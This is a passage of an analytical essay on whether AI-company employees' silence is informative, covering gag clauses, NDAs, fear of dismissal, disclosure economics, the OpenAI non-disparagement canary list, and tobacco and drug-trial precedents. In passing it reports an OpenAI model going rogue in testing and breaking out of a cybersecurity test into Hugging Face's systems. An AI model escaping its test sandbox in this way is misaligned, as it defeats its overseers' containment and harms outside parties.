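Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, was one of the four. In a two-page letter, he wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and said he planned to become invisible and study poetry. He did not say what Anthropic had done.

When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, his post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about a million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "Neither company is acting responsibly." A non-disparagement clause in force at either company would have forbidden that sentence. His contracts are not public, but he evidently didn't feel bound by such a clause. According to Mills, he still holds OpenAI equity. The end of OpenAI's equity threat may therefore have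 greatly reduced his financial risk in criticizing the company, which is some evidence that the old clause mattered.

But Coxon gave no details. Ian Krietzberg, a reporter at Puck News, said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic", because he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no screenshots, emails or specific examples. An ordinary NDA covers such material, so its absence fits Barnes's account well. Forlini also suggested Coxon's vagueness might help other researchers come forward, since they wouldn't feel they had to prove everything.

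Coxon may have had little to disclose about Anthropic after four months there. A reporter who interviewed him told PBS that Coxon wasn't criticising Anthropic in particular and believed no private company could develop AI safely. Having little to disclose is a weaker explanation for his silence about OpenAI, where he had spent much longer.

David Robinson had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, so he was well placed to know what its safety reports left out. He resigned in early October 2026 with an essay in The Atlantic. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care, and that AI companies should copy the layers of backup used at nuclear power plants. The press had already covered his main example, OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during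 testing. He later told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring, and that it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson was evidently free to condemn OpenAI's culture, and did so more harshly than most former employees had before 2024. His contract is not public either, so outsiders can't tell whether an NDA kept him from giving unpublished examples or whether he thought the public example was strong enough. Leike had revealed a specific internal problem, the shortage of computing power, before OpenAI changed its agreements. The freer terms of 2026 seem to have made sweeping criticism easier without producing more detail.

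Coxon also told Mills that he had left Anthropic without any shares and so no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Former employees who do own shares lose money if their criticism lowers the price, so they would still have a reason to stay silent if every gag clause ended.

### Fear of dismissal

Some insiders have concluded that they must leave to speak freely. Hinton quit Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the risks of AI, according to Fortune. Those who want to stay have to weigh what might happen to them if they speak out.

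In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, observe that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that this itself sends a message to colleagues. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who suspects otherwise may keep their own objections private.

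A former xAI engineer sued the company in California in June 2026. He claims that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The complaint gives only his side, so it is weak evidence about xAI's motives, but it put an allegation about the company's safety culture into court papers. Firing someone can frighten others into silence, but it can also lead the person who was fired to speak out.

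Companies also dismiss people for breaking confidentiality rules. OpenAI parted with three researchers on 1 October 2026 and told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it had fired two others in April 2024. Those two, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, had worked on the safety team that Leike led. Any company needs to punish real leaks, and in 2026 OpenAI described a breach of rules, not a dispute about safety. Still, the effect of the NDA on current staff is hard to separate from the fear of dismissal, because breaking the NDA is grounds for dismissal.

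The law leaves much of this risk with the employee. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who saw the danger and warned a government body beforehand. California's newer AI law protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

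Employees who are hard to replace have less reason to fear dismissal. Companies have offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and some of these researchers have considerable freedom to speak in public, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning while leading alignment work at Anthropic. A junior member of a policy team who did the same would be far easier to replace. The current employees who speak are therefore mostly those with the most bargaining power, who may not be the ones who saw a rushed test.

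### What would come back

Barnes's ranking is probably right for someone leaving an AI company now. Non-disparagement clauses have weakened at several companies, and the main remaining obstacles are NDAs, informal pressure and the wish to stay neutral. The ranking is less reliable for people who left OpenAI before May 2024, because of the threat to their equity. Fear of dismissal probably does more than any clause about criticism to keep current staff quiet. The table covers the effect of removing each kind of gag clause, and treats NDAs separately because no company is likely to abolish them.

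| Cause of silence | What it removes from the public record | Would ending gag clauses restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clause, with or without an equity threat | Leavers' opinions and criticism based on public facts | Mostly, though some of it would arrive years late |
| Self-concealing clause | The fact that a leaver promised silence | Yes, if the company tells signers clearly that they may mention it |
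| NDA | Specific, checkable facts, such as failed tests and how much computing power safety teams received | Only if companies or the law allowed disclosures about safety; trade secrets would stay secret |
| Fear of dismissal | Named testimony from current staff, especially junior staff | Very little |
| Companies' informal power | Criticism from people who still need access, collaborators or goodwill | No |
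| Wish to stay neutral | Judgements of particular companies by people in policy and safety testing | No |
| Shares still held | Criticism that might lower the owner's wealth | No, though ending equity threats would remove the risk of losing the shares outright |
| Reporting inside the company | Early warnings that managers hear and outsiders don't | No |
| No serious worry | Nothing critical, but also most favourable testimony | No |

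## What can be inferred from a particular person's silence?

A researcher who leaves an AI company, posts a friendly farewell and never mentions the company in public again may have no worries about it, or she may have worries that a contract or concern for her career keeps her from sharing. Economists have studied how much outsiders can learn from someone's silence since the early 1980s. Most of their models are about sellers, who know more about their goods than buyers do, but the reasoning also works for former employees.

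### When everyone can speak

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold from 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows the number. The seller may write a vague label or none at all, but not a false one. Buyers who see no label will conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would gain by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, they will infer that a box marked "at least six" holds exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to write the true number. This holds even for a seller with no competitors, provided that labels cost almost nothing and buyers can easily check them afterwards.

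Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may hold back any of several pieces of data about a product. By showing everything, the salesman can always get at least what the product is worth on those data. Buyers who understand the game don't overpay on average, so if no salesman gets less than that worth, none gets more either, and no salesman gains by hiding data. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism". It depends on his explicit assumption that buyers can tell when the salesman is keeping something back.

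A former employee's silence suggests the opposite of a seller's. A seller wants to hide that a box is empty, so a missing label means bad news. A worried researcher may want to publish bad news about her old company, so her silence suggests that she has none. In both cases, silence is evidence against whatever the person would have wanted to say, but only if the person could have said it.

### When some people can't speak

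Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast to release, so they can't assume that silence means the worst. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt" and explain that some managers with bad news will use it to hide that news.

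The apples show how large the effect can be. Suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and that half of all sellers never counted. Sellers who did count will label their boxes only if they hold more than some number *t*, the price (in apples) that buyers will pay for an unlabelled box. That price is the average content of all unlabelled boxes:

*t* = (½ × 50 + ½ × *t*/100 × *t*/2) ÷ (½ + ½ × *t*/100)

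The first term in the numerator stands for the uncounted boxes, which average 50 apples, and the second for the counted boxes with fewer than *t* apples, which average *t*/2. The solution is about 41. Sellers who know that their boxes hold fewer than 41 apples say nothing, and buyers pay them as if their boxes held 41. Sellers who never counted are underpaid, because their boxes hold 50 apples on average. If 80% of sellers had counted, the cutoff would fall to about 31, and if buyers knew that everyone had counted, it would fall to zero, as in Grossman's example.

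Gag clauses make it hard to tell why a former employee is silent. If she may say "I signed an agreement and can't comment", outsiders at least know not to draw conclusions from the rest of her silence. If the clause also forbids her to disclose it, outsiders can't tell her apart from someone with nothing to say. They also can't be sure that contented former employees who never signed anything were free to complain.

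Later events can remove some of the doubt. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extend Dye's idea to cases where investors learn of bad news from another source. If the manager then produces figures showing that things are less bad than feared, investors can tell that the manager had been holding the figures back. A commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a similar test for former OpenAI staff in positions of trust. It requires a bland statement about the company, and then independent evidence that the person probably knew of something bad and left it out because of the agreement. This is a fair standard for accusing someone of a breach of trust, but it is little use for forecasting because it works only once the bad news is out.

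### How far silence should move an estimate

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a former employee has serious concerns about her old company. If she has them and is free to speak, there is a 50% chance she says so publicly. If she has none, she says nothing.

Suppose 30 of 100 such leavers are worried, and only worried leavers speak, half of them doing so when free. If all 100 are free, 15 speak and 85 are silent, and 15 of the silent ones, or about 18%, are worried. If each has an 80% chance of being bound by a gag clause, then on average 24 of the 30 worried leavers are bound and three of the other six speak. That leaves 97 silent leavers, of whom 27, or about 28%, are worried. If all are bound, everyone is silent and 30% of the silent leavers are worried.

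In general, with a prior chance *p* of concerns, a chance *b* that the person is bound and a speaking rate *s* for worried people who are free:

chance of concerns, given silence = *p* × (1 − (1 − *b*) × *s*) ÷ (1 − *p* × (1 − *b*) × *s*)

The table gives the result for a prior of 30% and several speaking rates.

| Chance that the person is bound | Half of free, worried people speak | One in five speaks | One in twenty speaks |
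|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 26% | 29% |
| 50% | 24% | 28% | 29% |
| 80% | 28% | 29% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The last column is probably the most realistic for AI companies, where NDAs and fear of retaliation remain even after a non-disparagement clause is removed. At that column's rate, a forecaster learns almost nothing from one person's silence, even if that person signed no such clause. A departing employee's statement is far stronger evidence, and in this example it raises the estimate from 30% to 100%.

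One person's silence means even less when many people know the same thing. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models several interested parties who each decide whether to reveal what they know. When speaking is costly, adding potential speakers makes each one less likely to speak. If that carries over to AI companies, forecasters can infer less from the silence of one of 40 researchers who saw a failed test than from the silence of the only witness.

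The bottom row also assumes that worried and contented people are equally likely to sign. That is reasonable for a clause that staff sign when they are hired, before they have seen anything to worry about, but less so for exit agreements, which some worried leavers may refuse to sign, as Kokotajlo did. If 60% of worried leavers and 90% of contented ones signed, the chance that a given signer was worried would be about 22%. If a company instead asked only its likely critics to sign, a signer would be more likely to be worried than the average leaver.

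For a few people, a forecaster can put the chance of being bound by a gag clause close to 100%. Piper wrote in the comments on the canary post that Ilya Sutskever had a mutual agreement with OpenAI and that the Anthropic leaders who came from OpenAI probably did too. Unless OpenAI has since extended its 2024 release to such agreements, a forecaster can't infer anything about what these people saw there from their lack of public criticism.

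### How people read silence in practice

Even when everyone can speak, people tend to trust silence too much. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 subjects, mostly undergraduates. In each round a computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing, and then another player, the receiver, guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. By Grossman's reasoning, receivers should treat silence as a 1, so senders should report every number above 1.

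Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time, but a 2 only 44.5% of the time and a 1 only 11%. Withholding a 1 or a 2 made sense, because receivers who got no report guessed about 2.3 on average. In a version with ten numbers, receivers guessed 3.4 for unreported numbers that averaged 2.6.

Feedback helped players guess more accurately. When they learned the secret number after every round, their average guess after silence fell to 1.9. But forecasters rarely get such feedback, because a former employee who stays quiet for life never reveals what she thought. Jin and colleagues also found that players learned much more slowly when they saw only totals for the whole group.

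Information about a sender's reputation can make inferences from silence less accurate. In a later experiment, reported in *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) showed receivers a public signal related to the sender's hidden information. Senders disclosed less when the signal was more favourable, and receivers who got no disclosure moved their guesses towards the signal. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss was largest when the signal was moderately accurate, because it was then accurate enough to change receivers' guesses but too noisy to replace what senders withheld.

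A company's safety reputation is probably one of these middling signals. Someone who thinks of Anthropic as the careful company may assume that a quiet former Anthropic employee is content and a quiet former OpenAI employee is gagged. A lower starting estimate is reasonable for a company with a better record, but it is a mistake to lower it again because of the silence without asking whether the person could have spoken. A company with good safety grades also has less reason to publish awkward facts, such as the terms of its exit papers.

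Public information doesn't always have this effect. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) model a manager who discloses to investors with private information of their own, and find that public information can lead to more voluntary disclosure.

### The canary list

Some LessWrong users tried to make silence easier to interpret. On 30 May 2024, about a week after OpenAI announced that it was releasing former employees from non-disparagement obligations, a user called aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The idea came from the warrant canary, a notice in which a communications company says it has never received a demand for customers' data from US intelligence agencies. The agencies usually forbid companies to mention such demands, but a company that received one could take the notice down, and attentive customers would understand.

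A non-disparagement canary is a former employee's public statement that she is free to criticise her old employer. She doesn't have to post it in advance. If Bob and Joe say that OpenAI has released them, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous. The post listed over 500 possible signers, only five of whom had publicly reported a release, and asked anyone who was free to criticise OpenAI to say so in a comment or an email.

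The organisers were most concerned about people whose jobs now involved judging AI companies. They named, among others, Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute; Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart; and Charlotte Stix, head of governance at Apollo Research, which tests AI models. One commenter explained that readers of a policy paper would want to know if its writer owned OpenAI shares. They would want even more to know if she had promised not to criticise OpenAI in order to keep those shares, but the agreement would require her to hide that promise.

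The request produced corrections. Beth Barnes reported that OpenAI had released her, and Geoffrey Irving, Chris Painter and Remco Zwetsloot reported that they had never signed. Irving's case shows why a direct statement is useful. One commenter thought he was obviously free to speak because he had already criticised OpenAI in public. Another replied that he could have been bound and saying only as much as he thought he could get away with.

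Garrett Baker's *Which of the names below will I receive significant evidence are NOT...* (2024), a prediction market on the site Manifold, also let traders bet on nine people from the list. By September 2024, Barnes, Irving and Painter had resolved as "yes", and traders put the other six at between 59% and 70%. Late in the year Baker had no updates on the six, and traders were asking for a "no". But the question was whether Baker would receive evidence that someone was free. A person who was free and never mentioned it would count as a "no", so the market could not show who was still bound. Zwetsloot was among the six, although the canary post no longer listed him.

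The main objection to the list is that most people ignore such requests. Jacob Hilton, who had been under the agreement, gave several reasons in the comments. Some former employees were still worried about legal loose ends or deciding what to say, many did not want to be linked to a controversy, and most did not want to criticise OpenAI and so didn't think their status mattered much.

How strongly a signer's silence suggests that they are still bound depends on the response rate among those released. Suppose OpenAI had released 90% of signers. If only 1% of the people released had answered the request, the chance that a silent signer was still bound would be 10.1%, barely above the initial 10%. If 80% had answered, the chance would be 36%, and if 99% had, 92%. There were five reports among 500 names, so the real response rate was close to 1%.

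The list could also collect answers only from former employees who were free to speak, since anyone still bound would have broken the agreement by admitting it. Piper's inquiries were better evidence in this respect, because she let people tell her anonymously that they were still bound, and nobody had done so.

It was also sometimes unclear how free a person was to speak. Some of OpenAI's emails said that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", while others released people only from the non-disparagement clause and a ban on recruiting colleagues. One person who received a release thought they needed permission to mention it. Barnes was unsure whether her email had legal force, because the agreement said that changes needed both sides' signatures. According to Piper, people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, though OpenAI released them if they asked.

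Another commenter doubted that canaries would work against a determined company. Warrant canaries rely on the US government having much less power to compel speech, especially false speech, than to forbid it. Private contracts may have no such limit. A future exit agreement could require leavers to say they had signed nothing, which would make a canary worthless. The commenter still thought the 2024 request could work, because it was hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to lie.

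A compulsory declaration would get around the low response rate. One participant suggested that people taking independent leadership jobs in AI should state clearly that they have no conflicts of interest, including legal obligations. If a safety institute made this a condition of appointment, nearly every candidate without such conflicts would sign, so a refusal would be evidence of a conflict. The requirement may also have a further benefit, because in Kartik and colleagues' model, when people lose something by keeping quiet, each becomes more likely to disclose as the number of potential speakers grows. The reverse happens when they lose something by speaking.

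### What a clause reveals about the company

Grossman's argument applies to employers too. A company that expects its former employees to speak well of it gains by publicly releasing them from the gag clause, because their silence then counts in its favour. In the example above, releasing a former employee who stays quiet lowers the estimated probability that she has concerns from 30% to 18%. A company that keeps its clause gives up this advantage, and outsiders may reasonably ask why.

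A company may have a non-disparagement clause only because lawyers copy standard terms from one contract to the next. Sam McCandlish called Anthropic's clause standard. Suppose that 45% of careless companies and 30% of careful ones use an ordinary non-disparagement clause. A forecaster who thought a company was 50% likely to be careless would raise that to 60% on learning that it has one. If 5% of careless companies and 1% of careful ones threatened departing employees' vested equity, learning of such a threat would raise the same forecaster's estimate from 50% to 83%. These percentages are invented, but an unusual clause is probably stronger evidence of carelessness than an ordinary one.

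Even a harsh clause shows only that the company wants to prevent criticism, which may have nothing to do with safety. Meta, for example, used its clause against a book mostly about politics and management.

The way a company changes its gag clauses may be more informative than the fact that it had them. Google has dropped the clause for DeepMind's new hires, who have no inside knowledge yet, but at the last report had not dropped it for existing staff, who know the most. That may be because changing a template is easier than amending hundreds of signed contracts. If Google soon amends those too, the order of the changes will mean little.

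InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of The Washington Post's report, describes one DeepMind employee who thought the attempt to silence staff was revealing in itself. Another said that speaking out was often the only way the public learned about harm from AI.

### What DeepMind's quiet was worth

Before 3 November 2026, a forecaster might have noticed that DeepMind's London researchers rarely criticised the company and found this reassuring. Suppose she assumed that one of them was free to speak and, because he was silent, lowered her estimate of the probability that he had serious concerns from 30% to 18%. After the Post reported that his contract barred him from criticising the company for life, she should have returned to about 30%. His silence was not evidence either way, so it gave her no reason to go above 30%.

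The correction grows with the number of silent people she had counted. Suppose she began with a 50% estimate that DeepMind's safety culture was unsound. She thought that 60% of staff would be worried if it was unsound and 10% if it was sound, and that one worried person in five would speak out. A researcher's silence is then about 0.9 times as likely at an unsound company as at a sound one (0.88 ÷ 0.98). Ten silent researchers would have lowered her estimate to 25%. If the clause bound all ten, she should have gone back to 50%. Counting the clause itself as evidence, at the invented rate for an ordinary clause, would bring her to 60%.

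A full reversal goes slightly too far, because a clause can only silence people who know about it. Some London staff found it in their contracts only after Sofia Liguori had made hers public, so either something else had kept them quiet or they had no criticism to make. If half the researchers had forgotten the clause, the estimate for any one of them should have risen only to about 24%. Google's statement that it doesn't enforce the clause against former employees also makes their silence slightly stronger evidence, though a cautious one might not rely on that statement.

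The protest itself was also new evidence. InternetUA writes that London staff say they have very important information about AI that they can't share, but the quoted employees make no claim that strong, and none of them described a failed test or a broken safety commitment. The dozens who joined the internal discussion group were a small part of an office of about 1,200, and people can dislike a gag clause without knowing of a danger. So the protest supports a modest increase in concern about DeepMind, much smaller than the increase from removing the false reassurance.

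By July 2024, it was public that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses that outsiders had not known about. A forecaster who therefore gave DeepMind's researchers an even chance of being bound by one would have put her estimate for the quiet researcher at 24%, and the Post's report would have moved it by six points instead of twelve.

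## How did outsiders learn what tobacco and drug companies had kept out of the record?

Outsiders eventually saw much of what tobacco and drug companies had kept from them. That makes it possible to see what corrected the public record and to check how wrong it had been, which nobody can yet do for an AI company.

### Jeffrey Wigand's two agreements

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, became head of research at Brown & Williamson, then America's third-largest tobacco company, in January 1989. The company paid him more than $300,000 a year, and he believed his job was to help make a less harmful cigarette. By his account, the company dropped that project because selling a safer cigarette would mean admitting that the others were unsafe. He also objected to coumarin, a flavouring in its pipe tobacco that causes tumours in mice, and his superiors told him that removing it would hurt sales. Thomas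 Sandefur, the chief executive, had him fired in March 1993. Lawyers for Sandefur and the company have called Wigand's accounts of their conversations false.

Jeffrey Wigand's contract gave him severance pay and health insurance, which he needed because one of his children required expensive daily care. A few months later the company stopped both and sued him, claiming that he had broken his NDA by discussing his severance package. It restored the insurance only after he signed a stricter, lifelong NDA, according to 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), the broadcast that finally carried his story. The insurance gave the company leverage over him, much as vested equity later gave OpenAI leverage over departing employees.

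The new NDA did not stop Wigand from talking to federal investigators in 1994, after he had notified the company. In August 1995 he gave an interview to *60 Minutes*, the CBS news programme. In early November, while its producer was still checking the story, CBS's general counsel, Ellen Kaden, ordered the programme to drop it. According to AJR, a journalism magazine, she feared a claim of tortious interference (inducing someone to break a contract). The NDA was now keeping CBS quiet too, although the network had signed nothing with Brown & Williamson.

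In Frontline's interview *Victor Kovner*, Kovner, a press freedom lawyer, said the problem arose when Wigand's lawyer asked CBS to cover any liability under the NDA. A network that agrees to pay for a breach makes it easier to argue that it encouraged one. CBS had another reason to be nervous, because ABC had recently faced a $10 billion libel suit over its own tobacco reporting, and even a 1% chance of losing a suit that size has an expected cost of $100 million. A timeline by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, says some people at CBS reportedly also worried about its planned merger with Westinghouse. Mike Wallace, who had done the interview with Wigand, later said in PBS's *Mike Wallace reflects on the 60 Minutes tobacco story controversy* that the decision was "inexcusable" and made only for money.

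On 12 November Wallace told viewers that CBS could not show them an important interview with a tobacco insider. Nine days later Brown & Williamson sued the insider, Wigand, for theft, fraud and breach of contract (Carter, 1995, *Tobacco Company Sues Former Executive Over CBS Interview*). A Kentucky judge temporarily ordered him not to speak about his work at the company.

State lawsuits got around the gag clause. Mississippi was suing the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and its lawyers questioned Wigand under oath in late November. The Wall Street Journal obtained the transcript and published part of it in January 1996. Once his main charges were in print, CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February, about six months after recording it. Brown & Williamson dropped its suit against Wigand only as part of a wider settlement between the industry and the states in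 June 1997.

CBS described Wigand as the highest-ranking executive ever to reveal what went on inside a tobacco company. The company hired investigators to go through his life and a public relations consultant to spread what they found. When *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996) profiled him, he was teaching school for $30,000 a year and hiding in a hotel after death threats. Wigand warned that if the company destroyed his credibility, nobody else in the industry would follow him, so the campaign could also make other insiders less likely to speak out.

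### What the tobacco documents showed

Wigand's testimony would have been much easier to dismiss without the company's own papers. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, had taken thousands of pages of confidential reports and legal memoranda. The documents reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, whose team described them in a medical journal in July 1995. Brown & Williamson sued to recover the university's copies and lost, and the university put them on the internet.

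In April 1994 Sandefur told Congress under oath, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." But in 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, had written in a memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Glantz told 60 Minutes that Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, had known for thirty years that nicotine was addictive, and had also known that smoking caused cancer.

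Outsiders had learned without insiders' help that cigarettes were dangerous. The US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964 and called nicotine addictive in 1988. But outsiders could not find out what the companies themselves believed. Until the documents came out, a generous observer could suppose that the executives were honestly mistaken and would act once the evidence convinced them. The documents showed that some executives had been convinced decades earlier. Forecasters face the same uncertainty when they judge whether an AI company would act on a bad test result.

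The documents sometimes contained information that the witness didn't have. When Wigand joined the company as head of research, he asked whether it had ever studied nicotine's effects on the brain. Colleagues told him that it didn't do that kind of work, but the files showed that it did. If the head of research could be unaware of such work, one AI researcher's report of seeing no problems is fairly weak evidence that there were none.

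As a witness, Wigand also supplied information that was missing from the files. He said that after a meeting of research chiefs from British American Tobacco's companies, a Brown & Williamson lawyer rewrote the 18-page minutes to remove the discussion of a safer cigarette. If he was right, a historian with only the final minutes would conclude that the scientists had hardly discussed the subject.

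Litigation then opened far more of the archive. Minnesota's settlement with the industry in May 1998, and a settlement with 46 states that November, required the companies to make public tens of millions of pages of internal documents. This gave outsiders something close to the full story, about 35 years after Yeaman's memo. In 2006 a federal judge drew on that record to rule that the major companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

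### Reviews of passive smoking

Companies can also distort the record by adding favourable publications to it. For *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero collected 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995 on the health effects of breathing other people's smoke. Such reviews are meant to sum up the evidence for readers who can't read every study. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those.

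Researchers compared reviews of the evidence on passive smoking, accounting for each review's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer-reviewed. Only the author's ties to the tobacco industry predicted the conclusion. The odds of finding passive smoking harmless were 88 times as high for authors with those ties, which would turn a 10% chance of reaching that conclusion into about 91%. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few reviews, with a plausible range of 16 to 477, but even 16 would be a very large effect.

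The study can't show that money changed anyone's mind, since the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. In the restaurant example, this would be like paying happy diners to post reviews. Every review could be sincere, but readers would still see too many positive ones. Barnes and Bero also counted only known ties, so they classed any author with a hidden tie as independent, which would make the measured gap too small.

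Of 272 newspaper and magazine articles published between 1981 and 1994 about research on passive smoking, 62% concluded that the science was controversial. Only 15 of the 121 studies the articles mentioned came from the tobacco industry, but more than half of the newspaper articles quoted an industry representative.

### Drug researchers who signed away the right to publish

Drug companies pay university doctors to test their products, and the trial contracts often specify who may publish the results. In the late 1980s, Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared Synthroid, a thyroid drug sold by Boots, with cheaper versions and found that they worked equally well. Her contract forbade her to publish without the company's written consent. In 1995 she withdrew an article that a leading medical journal had accepted, after the university said it would not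 defend her in court. Boots's staff published a paper on her data that reached the opposite conclusion. Her article appeared in April 1997, more than six years after the study ended. It estimated that switching to the cheaper drugs could save Americans $356 million a year.

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing the drug deferiprone on patients with an inherited blood disorder, in trials partly funded by Apotex. She came to believe that the drug was failing in some of them and wanted to tell them. In 1996 Apotex ended the trials and threatened to take legal action if she did. She told her patients anyway and published her findings in 1998. Other specialists disputed her later warning that the drug might damage the liver, and regulators in Europe and the United States eventually approved it. Apotex therefore had a real scientific disagreement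 with her, but if she had given in to its threat, her patients would not have heard her side.

Contract wording matters in such disputes. In 2000 Immune Response, a biotechnology company, brought a $7 million legal action against Dong's university after researchers there refused to let the company insert its own statistical analysis and published negative results for its AIDS vaccine. This time the university argued that its contract allowed publication, and the article stayed in print.

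Famous disputes involve researchers who resisted, so they provide little evidence of how common gag clauses are. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, investigated this by reading the confidential protocols (detailed trial plans) that companies had to file with Danish ethics committees. They had turned to Denmark after failing to get access to protocols in Britain. In 22 of 44 company-initiated trials from 1994–95, the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 had other constraints. None of the published trial reports mentioned any of these constraints. Protocols from 2004 contained similar ones.

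*Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, a follow-up published in 2021, covered 42 Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013. Thirty of them restricted what the researchers could publish, including 29 of the 32 trials that industry fully funded and one of the ten that it partly funded. In almost a third of the 42 trials, researchers had to comply with the company's comments on a manuscript. None of the patient consent forms mentioned these restrictions. The research team also had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the files, so they could not share their detailed data.

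These restrictions were mostly milder than a non-disparagement clause. A company with the right to read a manuscript and delay it for a few months does not necessarily suppress anything. Universities also limited what they would accept. In a survey of 107 American medical schools published in 2005, more than 85% said they would not let a company revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish the results. But half would let the company write the first draft, and 41% would let it bar researchers from sharing the data with others after the trial ended. Employees at an AI company have no similar institution to negotiate for them before they sign.

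### Counting the missing antidepressant trials

Publication restrictions show that companies could hide results, but measuring how much stayed hidden requires finding the unpublished trials. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, found unpublished antidepressant trials in the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs can be sold in the United States.

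A company that wants the FDA to approve a drug must register in advance every trial it intends to rely on and state which outcome it will measure. It must later submit the results, including raw data that the FDA's statisticians analyse themselves. So the FDA had records of trials that never reached a journal and of what each trial had originally set out to show. Turner and colleagues searched the medical literature for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, and wrote to the manufacturer when they couldn't find a trial.

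The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug had beaten a placebo on the planned measure, and companies and researchers published 37 of them. The other 36 trials were negative or questionable. Companies and researchers published three of these as negative or questionable, left 22 unpublished, and published 11 with the emphasis on a positive result instead of the result on the planned measure. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 (94%), while the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive.

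The odds rule from the restaurant example can separate the effect of selective publication from that of relabelling. The true odds of a positive to a non-positive trial were 38 to 36, or almost even. Positive trials had a 97% chance of honest publication and the others 8%, which alone would have changed the odds to 37 to 3. Another 11 non-positive trials, about a third of the total, were relabelled as positive, which raised the odds to 48 to 3. The restaurant owner's refunds only removed complaints and did not turn any into praise.

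The drugs also looked stronger in the journals than they were. Turner and colleagues compared effect sizes, meaning the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the typical spread of patients' scores. The effect size was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. It was 0.37 in the FDA's own figures for just the published trials, so roughly 0.06 of the gap came from missing trials and the other 0.04 from how results were reported in the published ones.

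Antidepressants still beat placebo in the complete data, so unlike the tobacco files, the FDA's files did not overturn the main conclusion. Turner and colleagues also could not tell from the files whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing results or journal editors had rejected them, so the contract terms that Gøtzsche found may explain only part of why the results went unpublished.

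The second comparison, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), covered four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | Older drugs (12) | Newer drugs (4) |
|---|---|---|
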